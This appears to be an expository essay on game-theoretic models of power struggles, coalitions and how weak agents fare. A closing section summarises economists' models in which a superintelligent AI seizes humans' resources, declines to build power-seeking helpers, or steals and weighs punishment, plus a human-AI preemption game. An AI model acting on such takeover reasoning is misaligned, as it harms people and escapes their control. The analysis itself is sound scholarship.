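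| Attack | What would follow | Who refuses to join |
|---|---|---|
| Ben and Cleo eliminate Ada | Ben has 4 of the remaining 7 and eliminates Cleo | Cleo |
| Ada and Cleo eliminate Ben | Ada has 5 of the remaining 8 and eliminates Cleo | Cleo |
| Ada and Ben eliminate Cleo | Ada has 5 of the remaining 9 and eliminates Ben | Ben |

If two agents eliminated the third, the stronger of the two would then eliminate the weaker, so no pair attacks and all three survive. Polborn and Polborn (2025) point out in *Power Consolidation* that the three stay together because they don't trust each other. If Ben could commit to sparing Cleo, they would eliminate Ada, and Cleo's share of the prize would rise from a quarter to three sevenths.

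### Finding the coalition that survives

A coalition is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller self-enforcing group with more than half of the coalition's power. Each test depends only on smaller groups, so the definition can be applied step by step, starting with single agents, who are always self-enforcing because they have nobody to split from.

A coalition of two agents is self-enforcing only if they are equally powerful, since otherwise the stronger eliminates the weaker. A coalition of three agents with different amounts of power is self-enforcing if none of them has more power than the other two combined.

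The ultimate ruling coalition consists of the agents who remain once all the eliminations are over. To find it:

1. Mark every single agent as self-enforcing.
2. Test every pair, then every group of three, and so on up to the whole society, using the results for smaller groups.
3. List the self-enforcing coalitions that have more than half of the society's power. The society itself goes on the list if it is self-enforcing.
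4. Choose the coalition on the list with the least power.

Any two coalitions on the list share at least one member, because each has more than half of the power. Because of the way the agents divide the prize, that member gets a larger share in the coalition with less total power. So nobody in the least powerful coalition would prefer another one on the list, and its members are strong enough to impose their own.

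If we add Dan, who has a power of 10, the total is 22 and a coalition needs more than 11. Dan and any one or two of the others have enough, but he would have more than half of the power in each of these groups, even with Ada and Ben, where he has 10 of 19. He would then eliminate his partners, so none of these groups is self-enforcing. Ada, Ben and Cleo have 12 between them and are self-enforcing, so they eliminate Dan, although he is twice as strong as anyone else. Dan can offer Cleo any share of the prize to join him instead, but she has no reason to believe he would keep his promise.

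Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin reach the same answer from a bargaining game. A randomly chosen agent proposes a coalition, and its members vote in turn. If the yes votes carry more than half of the power, everyone outside the coalition is eliminated, and the remaining agents play the game again. If agents look ahead, at most one round of elimination takes place, because anyone who would be eliminated in a second round votes against the first.

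### How a small change overturns the result

With three agents, a tenth of a unit of power can decide who survives:

| Ada | Ben | Cleo | Who survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 3 | All three |
| 6.9 | 4 | 3 | All three |
| 7.1 | 4 | 3 | Ada |
| 5 | 4 | 3.9 | All three |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | Ben and Cleo |
| 5 | 4 | 4.1 | All three |

When Ben and Cleo each have 4, neither can eliminate the other, so they can safely join forces against Ada. If Cleo gains another tenth, Ben has to fear her, and Ada is safe again.

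Ben could even gain by becoming weaker. If he gave up one of his original 4 units, he and Cleo would have 3 each. They could eliminate Ada and each take half the prize, more than the third Ben used to get. Polborn and Polborn mention Fan's 2019 extension of the model, in which agents can destroy some of their own power to make an alliance credible.

Larger groups are just as sensitive to small changes in power. In an example from Polborn and Polborn, four agents have powers of 20, 11, 7 and 3, and all four survive. The three weaker agents have a combined power of 21 and could eliminate the strongest, but the one with 11 would then have more than half of the remaining power and would eliminate the other two. If the weakest agent's power rises from 3 to 5, the three have a combined power of 23. The agent with 11 now has less than half of that, so the three can eliminate the strongest agent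 and stay together.

If all agents are equally powerful, coalitions of 1, 2, 4 or 8 are self-enforcing. These are also the numbers of agents among whom an equal division lasts in a pillage game where wealth is power. If the agents' powers differ very slightly, the self-enforcing sizes become 1, 3, 7 and 15. Four generals with exactly equal armies can share power, but if their armies differ by a few soldiers, three of them can eliminate the fourth and stay together. More generally, a self-enforcing coalition stops being self-enforcing if it admits even a very weak member, because the original members can expel the newcomer.

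### When the winners grow stronger

In a pillage game where wealth is power, Ada, Ben and Cleo would not be safe with 5/12, 4/12 and 3/12 of the wealth, because Ben and Cleo could rob Ada and stop at half each, which would make them equally powerful. When power is fixed, they can't become equals this way, because Ben still has a power of 4 and Cleo a power of 3 however they divide the prize.

Polborn and Polborn also note that a victim in Jordan's game may keep some wealth, while an agent who loses in Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model is eliminated. Elimination makes Cleo's position worse, because once Ada is gone, nobody is left to help Cleo against Ben.

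*Self-enforcing coalitions with power accumulation* (Jandoc and Juarez, 2017) changes both assumptions. Agents gain power according to their share of the winnings, and losers can join later coalitions. Suppose there is a prize of 7, and each unit of it adds one unit of power. If Ben and Cleo win it and divide it in proportion to their power, Ben's power rises to 8 and Cleo's to 6, while Ada's stays at 5. Ada and Cleo can now outweigh Ben together. Deciding whether to join Ben is therefore harder for Cleo, because she has to consider every alliance that might follow.

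A stable coalition can also break up when its members grow more powerful. The four agents with powers of 20, 11, 7 and 3 all remain safe if they divide their winnings in proportion to power, because each one's share of the total power stays the same. If they instead divide the winnings equally and each gains 2, their powers become 22, 13, 9 and 5. The three weaker agents then have 27 between them, and none has more than half of it, so they can eliminate the strongest, who should therefore refuse the equal split.

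In his doctoral thesis, *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation*, Jandoc (2016) looked for a rule for choosing coalitions in such models that would satisfy both self-enforcement and rationality. Rationality here means roughly that agents choose the coalition that gives them the most. Self-enforcement sometimes fails when power accumulates. To satisfy both conditions, he had to restrict either how much power agents can have or which coalitions can form.

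### When the stronger side can lose

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin predict at most one round of eliminations, but real power struggles often have several. Polborn and Polborn give the example of the Soviet leadership after Lenin's death in 1924. Stalin first sided with Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky. He then sided with Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky to expel Zinoviev and Kamenev, and by 1930 he had expelled those three too. His early allies would have refused to help him if they had been sure he would later expel them.

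Polborn and Polborn explain such sequences by making the outcome of a fight uncertain. An attacking side with power *a* beats a defending side with power *d* with probability

aᵏ / (aᵏ + dᵏ).

The larger k is, the more reliably the stronger side wins. As k grows without limit, the stronger side becomes almost certain to win, as in the original model.

If k is 2, their formula gives Ada and Ben a 90% chance of eliminating Cleo. Ben then has a 39% chance of beating Ada, so his chance of winning the whole prize is about 35%, slightly better than the third he would get in peace. So he joins the attack, even though he knows that Ada will turn on him afterwards and probably win.

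If k is 8, no two agents would agree to attack the third. But Polborn and Polborn also let an agent start a fight without finding a partner first, and Ben can use this to force Cleo's hand:

1. Ben attacks Ada. Whoever wins will attack Cleo next, so she can no longer choose peace.
2. If she stays out, Ada will probably win, and Cleo has less than a 3% chance of being the last survivor.
3. If she joins Ben, they have a 94% chance of beating Ada. Cleo then has a 9% chance of beating Ben, so her overall chance is between 8% and 9%.
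4. She joins him, although she would have had a quarter of the prize in peace. Ben ends up with everything 85% of the time.

Polborn and Polborn prove that this attack draws in the weakest agent whenever the three differ in power, none has half or more of the total, and k is large enough. This is a serious problem for the case of 3, 4 and 5, where the three agents are safe because an attack needs a willing partner. They may not be safe if one of them can start a fight without a partner's agreement. If the stronger side is certain to win, Cleo loses everything whether or not she joins Ben, so she has no reason to help him, but even a small chance that the weaker side wins gives her a reason to join.

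In this model, three agents rarely share power for long. Their arrangements last only when all three differ substantially in power and k is neither too small nor too large. An agent who turns down a fight is assumed to expect peace, which favours stability. If agents also feared an attack from somebody else, even fewer arrangements would last.

Costly fighting doesn't necessarily hold the coalition together. It may deter two members from fighting each other after they eliminate the third, which makes eliminating the third safer. If Cleo knows that Ben would find a second war too costly, she has less to fear from joining him in the first.

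### How far ahead people look

Jandoc and Juarez (2019), in *An Experimental Study of Self-Enforcing Coalitions*, tested the theory on 132 undergraduates at the University of Hawaii. In each game, three students had powers of 20, 35 and 45. As with 3, 4 and 5, any two could eliminate the third, and the stronger of the two could then eliminate the weaker. If the students had all looked ahead and expected the others to do so, nobody would have been eliminated.

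A randomly chosen student proposed a coalition, and its members voted. If the vote passed, the members played on without the others. Two remaining students could agree to share the money, or the stronger could use a majority of the power to take it all. Over 11 sessions, the students played up to 15 games each, with new partners and newly drawn powers every time. The first two games were for practice. After that, each group played for $5, except that the last game was worth $50 in five sessions and $20 in three.

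At least one player was eliminated in most of the 536 paid games. At least half of the first few games ended with one player taking everything. All three players survived in about 30% of games 3 to 8 and about 40% of later games, a statistically significant increase.

More money may have made the students more careful, but the evidence is weak. In the last game, all three survived in 62% of groups playing for $50 and 40% of those playing for less, though elsewhere the paper gives the $50 figure as close to 70%. The difference was significant in a regression on all the games, but not when Jandoc and Juarez compared whole sessions, of which only five had the $50 prize. Raising the prize to $20 had no clear effect.

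The weakest players most needed to look ahead, but only about half of them turned down a place in a pair. They did better when they made the proposals themselves, and 60% of their proposals kept all three players. But in 34%, they offered to join the player with 35, who ended up with all the money 79% of the time when that offer passed.

The stronger players had good reason to depart from the theory. Those with 35 offered the weakest player a pair in 73% of their proposals, which earned them $2.84 on average. They would have received $1.75 if all three had shared the $5. A player with 45 also gained from offering the weakest a pair, though the advantage shrank as the weakest players became warier:

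| Proposal by the player with 45 | Average earnings, early games | Average earnings, later games |
|---|---|---|
| A pair with the weakest player | $2.81 | $2.28 |
| All three players | $1.05 | $1.65 |

A strong player who looks ahead will still propose a pair if enough weak players are likely to accept, so a low survival rate doesn't mean that most of the students were short-sighted. Jandoc and Juarez compared each student's choices with three patterns of play. The theory's predictions were the best fit for 44% of students, the most profitable response to how others actually played for 33%, and short-sighted play for 23%. The short-sighted share fell from 29% in early games to 19% in later ones. The categories are rough because the patterns often include the same choice. For instance, a stronger player accepts a pair with a weaker one under both the theory and the most profitable response.

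Some students may have kept all three players in because it seemed fair, which would make them look more far-sighted than they were. Jandoc and Juarez acknowledge that their experiment can't fully separate fairness from foresight. But they doubt that fairness explains much, because the great majority of students who formed a pair with a weaker player then tried to take all the money.

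## When does an agent with almost no power keep anything?

The weakest students in Jandoc and Juarez's experiment held a fifth of the power in their group, which made them worth recruiting. An agent with a thousandth of everyone else's power has much less to offer. To see how such an agent fares in each model, we can hold everyone else's power fixed and let its power shrink towards zero. Calculations not credited to a named paper are new derivations from the models' definitions.

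### Leftovers in the jungle

In Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle economy, strength is only a ranking, so the weakest agent gets the same bundle whether it is slightly weaker than the agent above it or a million times weaker.

With a single good, the weakest agent gets what remains after every stronger agent has taken as much as it can use. If there are 100 units, and Ada and Ben are both stronger than Cleo, Cleo gets something only if Ada and Ben together can use fewer than 100.

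- If Ada and Ben can use 40 units each, 20 are left for Cleo.
- If they can use 60 each, Ada takes 60, Ben takes the other 40, and Cleo gets nothing.

Cleo's share reaches zero when Ada and Ben can each use 50 units. A larger stock of 130 units would leave her 10 even if they used 60 each. A third strong agent who can also use 40 units would take her 20, which would hurt her as much as the rise in appetites.

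Cleo does worse if the consumption bound represents how much an agent can protect, an interpretation that Piccione and Rubinstein mention. Ada and Ben might then leave 20 units because together they can guard only 80. But Cleo is weak, so she can probably guard very little of those 20.

### Safety from the loot being stolen again

In the robbery game from *The curse of wealth and power*, everyone always wants more. Yet if Ada holds 5, Ben 3 and Cleo 2, Cleo keeps her 2 because Ada would take anything Ben stole. Piccione and Rubinstein compare this with a version in which a robber gets only what the victim started with. Ben can then keep what he steals, so he robs Cleo.

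Cleo's safety also depends on how many agents there are. Suppose Dan joins as the weakest agent, with 0.5. Ada still robs Ben, since he has 3 and Cleo could have at most 2.5 even after robbing Dan. Ben still does nothing. But now nobody is about to rob Cleo, so she can safely rob Dan.

If a fifth agent joins with 0.1, it is safe, because Dan has no reason to rob it when Cleo would take the proceeds. The pattern continues as long as each agent starts with more than all the weaker ones put together and robbery costs less than the smallest holding. The weakest agent, however weak, keeps everything if the number of agents is odd and loses everything if it is even.

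### When power is wealth, the poorest agent needs an equal

In Jordan's leading pillage game, an agent with almost no power is simply an agent with almost no wealth. The stable set contains the allocations in which every holding is zero or a power of one half. Unless one agent owns everything, the smallest positive holding in such an allocation always belongs to an even number of agents:

1. Call the smallest positive holding 1/2ᵏ, and suppose that m agents have it.
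2. Multiply every holding by 2ᵏ. The total rises from 1 to 2ᵏ, which is even.
3. Each of the m smallest holdings becomes 1. Every larger one becomes 2, 4, 8 or some higher power of two, so these are all even.
4. Subtract the larger holdings from the total. An even number remains, and it equals m.

An agent who is poorer than everyone else therefore has nothing in any allocation that lasts.

A very poor agent may not be safe even if another agent holds the same amount, because the number of agents limits how small a lasting holding can be. If two of the poorest holders pool their wealth and count as one, the holdings are still powers of one half, there is one fewer holder, and the smallest holding has at most doubled. With n agents, at most n − 1 such mergers leave a single owner of everything, so the smallest holding must have been at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. This minimum is ¼ for three agents and 1/512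 for ten.

Under other power functions, the poorest agent may keep something even if no other agent holds the same amount. In the game that combines square roots of wealth with a little strength in numbers, one lasting division is about (0.43, 0.43, 0.14). But Jordan's finiteness theorem applies to every pillage game, so every stable set has a smallest positive holding. An agent that starts with less than that either loses what it has or ends up with more.

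A weak agent is safer when only one other agent is stronger than when all the others are. Ada can have half the wealth while 64 others have 1/128 each, and this allocation lasts. Each of the 64 is far weaker than Ada, but together they match her, and none is weaker than the rest.

Their position depends on wealth being the only source of power. Kerber and colleagues let agents have strength that doesn't depend on what they own. Suppose Cleo has no such strength, while Ada and Ben each have some, totalling more than 1. The theorem implies that Cleo has nothing in any core allocation. Even if she owned all the wealth, her power would be only 1, and Ada and Ben could together take it from her.

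### Two rivals and a third agent with 1%

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo hold (0.55, 0.44, 0.01), and power again equals wealth. Ada has more power than the other two combined, 0.55 to 0.45, and takes everything. That allocation is the only one in the stable set that the agents can reach from here by a successful raid, so Cleo's 0.01 doesn't affect the outcome.

At (0.495, 0.495, 0.01), neither Ada nor Ben has a majority, and Cleo can give one to either of them:

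| Raid | Power of the two sides | Stable allocations it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Ada and Ben rob Cleo | 0.99 against 0.01 | (½, ½, 0) |
| Ada and Cleo rob Ben | 0.505 against 0.495 | (½, ¼, ¼) or (½, 0, ½) |
| Ben and Cleo rob Ada | 0.505 against 0.495 | (¼, ½, ¼) or (0, ½, ½) |

Cleo may therefore end up with nothing, a quarter or a half. The last would be fifty times what she started with.

The model doesn't determine which of these happens, because Ada gains 0.005 and ends up with exactly half whether she joins Ben or Cleo. If she had any doubt about her estimate of Ben's wealth, she would probably join him in raiding Cleo. They would win that raid even if their estimates were badly wrong, whereas an error of slightly more than 0.01 could make the raid on Ben fail.

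Cleo can affect the outcome only when the difference between Ada's wealth and Ben's is smaller than her own wealth. Suppose we know only that Cleo has 0.01, and we treat every division of the other 0.99 between Ada and Ben as equally likely. The difference is below 0.01 about 1% of the time. In all other cases, the richer of the two has more than half and takes everything. Even if Cleo got half of the total wealth whenever she could affect the outcome, she would end up with about 0.005 on average, half of what she started with. If she started with a tenth as much, her chance of affecting the outcome would be about a tenth as large.

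A rule requiring consent can protect an agent with almost no power when an even balance of power doesn't. In Jordan's dollar-voting game, Ben needs Ada's votes to rob Cleo, so Cleo could keep even a millionth of the wealth, provided Ada has exactly half.

### Why ruling coalitions drop a weak enough member

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model doesn't let a weak agent gain wealth and become strong. If everybody else's power stays fixed, an agent whose power is small enough never survives. The proof considers every group of the other agents that the weak agent might join:

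1. Suppose the group is self-enforcing. Its members can then expel a weak newcomer, so the enlarged group is not self-enforcing.
2. Suppose the group isn't self-enforcing. It must contain a self-enforcing faction that outweighs the rest of the group by some margin. If the weak agent has less power than this margin, the faction can still expel everyone else after the weak agent joins. The enlarged group isn't self-enforcing either.
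3. There are only finitely many groups, so one of these margins is the smallest. An agent with less power than that, and less than any other agent, can't belong to any self-enforcing coalition except the one it forms alone. On its own, it is too weak to eliminate the others.

Ada, Ben and Cleo have powers of 5, 4 and 3, so the smallest margin between any two of them is 1. If Dan joins with 0.9, the other three remove him and share power as before. If he joins with 1.1, Ben, Cleo and Dan have 8.1 of the 13.1 units, and none of them has more than half of the 8.1, so they can eliminate Ada and stay together. Ada, the strongest agent, then gets nothing, and Dan gets about 14% of the prize.

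Dan survives in the second case because he breaks a near-tie between Ben and Cleo. The same effect appears with two strong agents and one very weak one:

| Ada | Ben | Cleo | Who survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 490 | 20 | All three |
| 500 | 490 | 5 | Ada |
| 496 | 494 | 5 | All three |
| 495 | 495 | 5 | Ada and Ben |

In the first row, Cleo's 20 is more than the gap of 10 between Ada and Ben, so all three are safe for the same reason as the group of 5, 4 and 3. Cleo also protects Ben, because Ada would eliminate him if Cleo weren't there. In the second row, Cleo has less than the gap between Ada and Ben, so she and Ben are both eliminated.

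In the last row, Cleo is ruined because Ada and Ben are equally powerful and can safely remove her and share the prize. In a pillage game, exact equality between them gives Cleo a chance of an alliance, because wealth taken from Ben would make her stronger. Here her power stays at 5 whatever she wins, so she would not be safe in an alliance with either Ada or Ben.

If she survives, she gets only about 2% of the prize, because the survivors divide it in proportion to power and she has 20 of their 1,010 units. A tie-breaker in this model can't bargain for a larger share, because nobody can make a binding promise to give her one.

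### Weak allies when fights are uncertain

A small weight is much less useful if the weaker side sometimes wins. Polborn and Polborn give the Second Triumvirate in Rome as an example of three unequal leaders. Lepidus was clearly the weakest, and Octavian and Mark Antony seemed about equally strong. Octavian moved against Lepidus in 36 BC, and Antony did not intervene. Octavian later defeated Antony too.

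The group of 500, 490 and 20 is stable when the stronger side always wins. Suppose instead that k is 2 in the formula, so each side's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its power.

1. Ada attacks Ben. If Cleo stays out, Ada wins 51% of the time.
2. The winner then attacks Cleo and almost certainly beats her. Ada's chance of ending up with everything is about 50.9%, slightly better than the 49.5% of the prize she would have in peace.
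3. Cleo's chance of being the last survivor is about 0.16% if she stays out. It would be about half that if she joined either side, since she might then lose the first fight as well.

Cleo does best as a bystander, but she would much rather have kept her 2% in peace. Her 20 units can't preserve it, because Ada doesn't expect her to use them.

Cleo would join Ben only if fights were far more predictable, with k at about 35 or more. Ada would then no longer want to attack, but Ben could draw Cleo into a fight, as he can in the group of 5, 4 and 3. Cleo's support would give him about a two-thirds chance of beating Ada, and Cleo would be no threat to him afterwards. Her small weight would help decide which rival wins, but she would still be eliminated.

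### What resistance is worth

The costless models leave out the trouble a weak agent can cause an attacker. Models from the economics of conflict include it, because even a defender with no hope of winning may force the attacker to spend something. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a contest in which one side has an advantage even when both have the same number of weapons. A simple version of this contest shows how much a weak side can gain by fighting.

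Two sides compete for a prize worth 1. The weak side spends x on fighting and the strong side spends y, but the weak side's effort counts only b times as much, where b is between 0 and 1. The weak side wins with probability

bx / (bx + y).

Neither side recovers its effort, whether it wins or loses. Each therefore adds effort until one more unit would raise its expected winnings by only one unit. This gives by / (bx + y)² = 1 for the weak side and bx / (bx + y)² = 1 for the strong side. Both conditions hold only if x = y, so both sides put in the same effort, b/(1 + b)².

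The weak side therefore wins with probability b/(1 + b), and after paying for its effort it has

b/(1 + b) − b/(1 + b)² = b²/(1 + b)².

The table gives the results as percentages of the prize:

| b | Weak side's expected winnings | Each side spends | Weak side's net gain | Strong side's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 22.2% | 11.1% | 44.4% |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 8.3% | 0.8% | 82.6% |
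| 0.01 | 0.99% | 0.98% | 0.01% | 98.0% |

When b is small, the weak side's expected winnings fall roughly in proportion to b, but its net gain falls with the square of b. An agent that fights a tenth as effectively as its rival wins about one time in eleven. Its expected winnings are 9.1% of the prize, and it spends nearly all of that, 8.3% of the prize, on weapons. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that the winning probabilities can also stand for shares of a divided prize, in which case the weak agent would get 9.1% every time and still spend 8.3% on weapons.

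If both sides could agree to disarm and divide the prize in the same percentages, the weak side would keep its full 9.1%. But nobody can enforce such an agreement under anarchy, and if the weak side disarms alone, the strong side can take everything with almost no effort.

The weak side would do better if luck mattered more in fighting, because extra weapons would then be less useful to both sides. Garfinkel and Skaperdas raise each side's weapons to a power m, which measures how effective the weapons are. The calculation above uses m = 1. If m is ½ and b is still 0.1, the weak side wins as often as before but each side spends half as much, so the weak side's net gain rises from 0.8% of the prize to about 5%.

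### Hirshleifer's paradox of power

*The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) seems to contradict this bleak picture. Hirshleifer observed that poorer or smaller contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones, and explained that they have reason to invest relatively more in conflict. He suggested that this helps explain why politics redistributes income from the rich to the poor.

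Garfinkel and Skaperdas show how this works in a model where each side divides its resources between guns and butter. All the butter goes into a common pot, which the winner of a contest takes. Suppose Ada has 120 units of resources and Ben has 60, they are equally good at making guns and butter, and m is 1.

1. Ada and Ben each put 45 units into guns. This is three eighths of Ada's resources and three quarters of Ben's.
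2. Ada makes 75 units of butter and Ben makes 15, so the pot contains 90.
3. They have the same number of guns, so each expects to get 45.

Ada started with twice as much as Ben and ends up no better off. Most of the butter Ben might win is Ada's, so he gives up little by fighting and fights harder than she does. Hirshleifer calls such complete equalisation the strong form of the paradox. In the weak form, the gap narrows but doesn't close.

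With m = 1, the strong form holds only if Ben has more than a third of Ada's resources. If he has less, he puts everything into guns and still can't match hers. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also warn that the equal outcome may not hold with more general ways of producing butter.

The weak form can survive even when Ben is extremely poor. Suppose Ada has 100 units and Ben has 1, all of which he spends on guns. Ada's best response depends on how decisive weapons are:

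| m | Ada's spending on guns | Ben's chance of winning | Butter Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 10.0% | 9.0 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 3.0% | 2.8 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 0.8% | 0.8 |

When m is 1, Ben expects nine times as much butter as he could have made. Ada could buy more guns, but each one reduces the amount of butter she could win. When m is 4, Ben expects less than the one unit he could have made, and Ada's advantage is greater than it was at the start. This agrees with Hirshleifer's finding that the richer side gains on the poorer side only when conflict is decisive enough.

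The weak side did badly in the previous contest because its effort counted for less, even though it had no shortage of resources. The paradox concerns agents who are poor but whose guns are as effective as those of the rich. Suppose m is 1 and Ben has 1 unit of resources against Ada's 100. If each of his guns counts a hundredth as much as hers, he expects about 1 unit of butter. If each counts a thousandth as much, he expects about 0.3. In this example, he gains from the contest only if the ratio of his guns' effectiveness to hers is greater than the ratio of his resources to hers.

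Garfinkel and Skaperdas also assume that each side's original resources are secure and only the butter can be captured, a protection Ben wouldn't have in the jungle or the pillage game. Ada can't seize his one unit before he turns it into weapons. If she could, as any stronger agent can in Jordan's game, Ben would have nothing to fight with. The paradox of power is therefore good evidence that poverty alone needn't make an agent helpless, but much weaker evidence about an agent whose means of resistance can also be taken.

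### What can protect a weak agent

In these models, a weak agent can keep something under three conditions. The first is that the strong agents have all they want before the goods run out. This protection can survive any increase in their power, but it disappears if their appetites grow faster than the stock of goods. If Ada and Ben each use 40 units of a fixed stock of 100 now, and each uses 5% more every year, nothing is left for Cleo after five years.

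The second is that the gap in power between strong rivals is smaller than the weak agent's own power, so the weak agent can tip the balance. This protects it only while the gap stays that small. In the group of 500, 490 and 20, a 3% rise in Ada's power would give her more than half of the total, and she would eliminate both of the others. This protection is also the least certain of the three, because a pillage game doesn't determine whether the rivals seek the weak agent's support or rob it, and two exactly equal rivals in a ruling coalition don't need it.

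The third is that the weak agent's holdings are worth less than the cost of taking them. In the contest above, the strong side can attack with as little effort as it likes, so even a tiny prize is worth fighting for. If a raid has a fixed cost, small holdings may be safe. Suppose launching a raid costs 10 units. If Cleo fights a tenth as effectively as Ada, Ada nets about 83% of Cleo's holdings before subtracting the launch cost, so she gains from the raid only if Cleo has more than 12.1 units. If Cleo can't resist at all, the threshold falls to 10.

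Nearly all of this protection comes from the cost of the raid rather than Cleo's resistance. The protection also gives her a reason to stay poor, since saving a little more could make her worth robbing. It depends on Ada having to pay separately for each victim. If one raid costs 10 units and can reach fifty people who hold 1 unit each, none of them is safe.

These models cover a single contest or a single round of taking, so they leave out any wish to spare the weak for what the weak might produce later.

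## What follows if an AI is the strongest agent?

Two economists have asked how humans would fare if the strongest agent were an artificial superintelligence, an AI whose abilities far exceed those of the best humans. Joshua Gans puts an AI into the jungle economy and argues that it might choose not to become powerful. Henry Thompson assumes the AI is already powerful and asks when it would gain by leaving people something. In both models, the AI does not care about human welfare.

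### An AI in the jungle

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI given the goal of making as many paperclips as possible turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

Gans's jungle has one resource, one AI, and humans whose strengths range from 0 to 1. A human of strength s holds f(s) units of the resource. The other rules come from Houba and colleagues' version of the jungle economy, in which an agent can rob any number of weaker agents at once.

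His first proposition is that if the AI is stronger than every human and could always use more of the resource, the only equilibrium gives it everything. An AI that could use only a limited amount would leave the rest to the humans.

Gans expects an AI that can use only some resources to find ways to use more. A paperclip maker may at first need only certain metals, but it can research ways of making paperclips from other things. In his model, it devotes resources to this research until one more unit of them makes only one more unit usable, or until it can use all resources. The bound on consumption protects the weak in Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle, but the AI in Gans's model can remove it through research. A modest goal might not help either. Gans repeats Bostrom's point that an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips might keep consuming resources to check its count, because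 it could never be completely certain that it had finished.

### When it pays to become the strongest

The first proposition assumes that the AI is already the strongest agent. Gans then supposes that it starts with no power and has to use resources to gain it. Reaching strength y uses up c(y) and lets the AI take everything held by humans weaker than y. The AI chooses y to maximise what is left for paperclips, which is the total it takes minus c(y).

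His second proposition gives two conditions under which the AI becomes stronger than every human. The first implies the second, so it is enough to check that, at every level of strength, the next human's holdings are worth more than the extra power needed to take them.

Suppose the humans hold 100 units, spread evenly.

- If c(y) = 30y², the last step up costs at a rate of 60 and brings in resources at a rate of 100. The AI climbs to the top, spends 30 units on power and has 70 for paperclips.
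- If c(y) = 100y², further power stops paying at y = ½. The AI takes 50 units, spends 25 and makes paperclips from the other 25. The stronger half of the humans lose nothing.

The AI must also pay for each step with what it has already taken, which can stop it even when reaching the top would be profitable. If stronger humans are richer, with f(s) = 200s, and reaching strength y costs 90y, the AI would end up 10 units ahead at the top. But until it reaches a strength of 0.9, it has spent more than it has taken, so it can't get there without credit or help. Gans notes that in philosophers' scenarios, the AI usually starts by persuading people or trading services with them.

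### Why it might not switch on a stronger helper

So far the AI buys power as if from a shop. Gans argues that it would really have to learn how to get power, and he adds two assumptions about that:

1. An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals.
2. Gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power.

The paperclip AI has no power of its own. If it switches on a helper built to accumulate power, the helper becomes stronger than the paperclip AI and wants every available resource for its own purpose. The helper can then rob the paperclip AI, which makes no paperclips as a result. If the paperclip AI leaves the helper switched off, it can still make some. The paperclip AI therefore has the same control problem with the helper that humans have with the paperclip AI. Gans's third proposition is that no AI will switch on a power-seeking AI unless it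 is power-seeking itself.

The paperclip AI can still employ research AIs. Because they don't accumulate power, it can withhold resources from them, and they won't switch on a power-seeking AI.

An obvious way round this is to give the helper the goal of collecting resources and handing them over. Gans replies that such a helper would have no purpose once it had finished, and would have to switch itself off. If it thought there was any chance that someone might still need it, or that it might need more power, it would carry on accumulating, using resources that the paperclip AI wanted.

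Gans concedes that the third proposition depends on the helper being a separate agent. An AI that could improve itself directly while keeping its original goal would have nobody to fear, and the second proposition would apply again. He says his paper can't answer whether such an AI is possible. He called the argument preliminary when he announced it in *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (Digitopoly, 2017).

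### How certain the AI has to be

The third proposition treats the loss of control as certain. One reply in *AI and the paperclip problem*, a LessWrong discussion of Gans's argument, is that an AI might accept very poor odds. Suppose it can make a million paperclips by trading peacefully, or a trillion if it builds a stronger helper that turns out to share its goal. If it maximises the expected number of paperclips, it should build the helper whenever the chance of success exceeds one in a million. An AI that valued each extra paperclip less than the last would be more careful, but if value rose with the square root of the number, it would still build the helper at any chance above one in a thousand.

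According to the same reply, an AI could copy its goal into a successor more easily than humans could write down their values, because it already has code that describes the goal. Another participant objects that this code may not be in a part that can be removed and reused.

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, gives another reason copying might fail. If the first AI gets credit only for paperclips it makes itself, a second AI with an exact copy of that rule would get credit only for its own. The two would then compete for the same steel, and the second would be better at getting it.

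Salib calls Gans's assumptions contestable and tries to reach a similar conclusion without them. He argues that the outcome depends on the order in which an AI acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising that an improved AI could be dangerous to it, and aligning the improved AI with its own goals. He expects an AI to recognise the danger well before it can solve alignment, since humans already recognise the danger and haven't solved alignment. An AI at roughly human level would then prefer to wait before improving itself. He adds that groups of AIs may be able to cooperate better than humans do to avoid an arms race.

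On this account, the restraint lasts only until some AI learns to align its successors. It also applies only to what AIs would choose to do. People can build a power-seeking AI themselves, which may be the greater threat, according to the summary of Gans's argument in the LessWrong discussion.

Gans draws a stronger conclusion from his model than it supports. AIs that stay powerless can get resources only through voluntary trade, so he says the existence of a paperclip AI can't make humans worse off. The people who sell it steel gain, but its demand raises the price of steel, and anyone who has to buy steel without owning any is worse off. If the AI buys farmland, the same is true of food.

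### Punishing a theft

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson 2026) makes the case harder by assuming an AI strong enough to control any helpers. The AI wants zinc, which humans own, and can either buy it or steal it. The paper starts with humans who can still punish theft, then removes their advantages one at a time.

At first, a government can recover stolen zinc and punish the AI, for example with fines or a cap on its electricity. The AI prefers theft to trade but would rather trade than be caught and punished. It will therefore trade if it believes the humans would respond to a theft, and they would do so only if they would lose less by responding than by accepting the theft.

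If punishing the AI costs the humans 4, their threat to do so is credible when it steals zinc worth 10. When it steals zinc worth 3, they are better off letting it go, however severe the punishment would have been. Thompson accepts that humans might tolerate some losses, as societies tolerate some crime. But his model includes only one theft, and an AI that could steal 3 units repeatedly might take a great deal. The humans would then have more reason to punish the first theft.

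The ability to punish an AI can also be dangerous if it lets humans strike first. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game in which humans choose between trusting an AI and pre-empting it, while the AI chooses between cooperating and fighting. If the AI prefers to cooperate when humans trust it, the game has two equilibria, one in which both sides stay peaceful and one in which both attack. An AI that expects an attack has more to gain from fighting, so fear on either side can lead both to attack.

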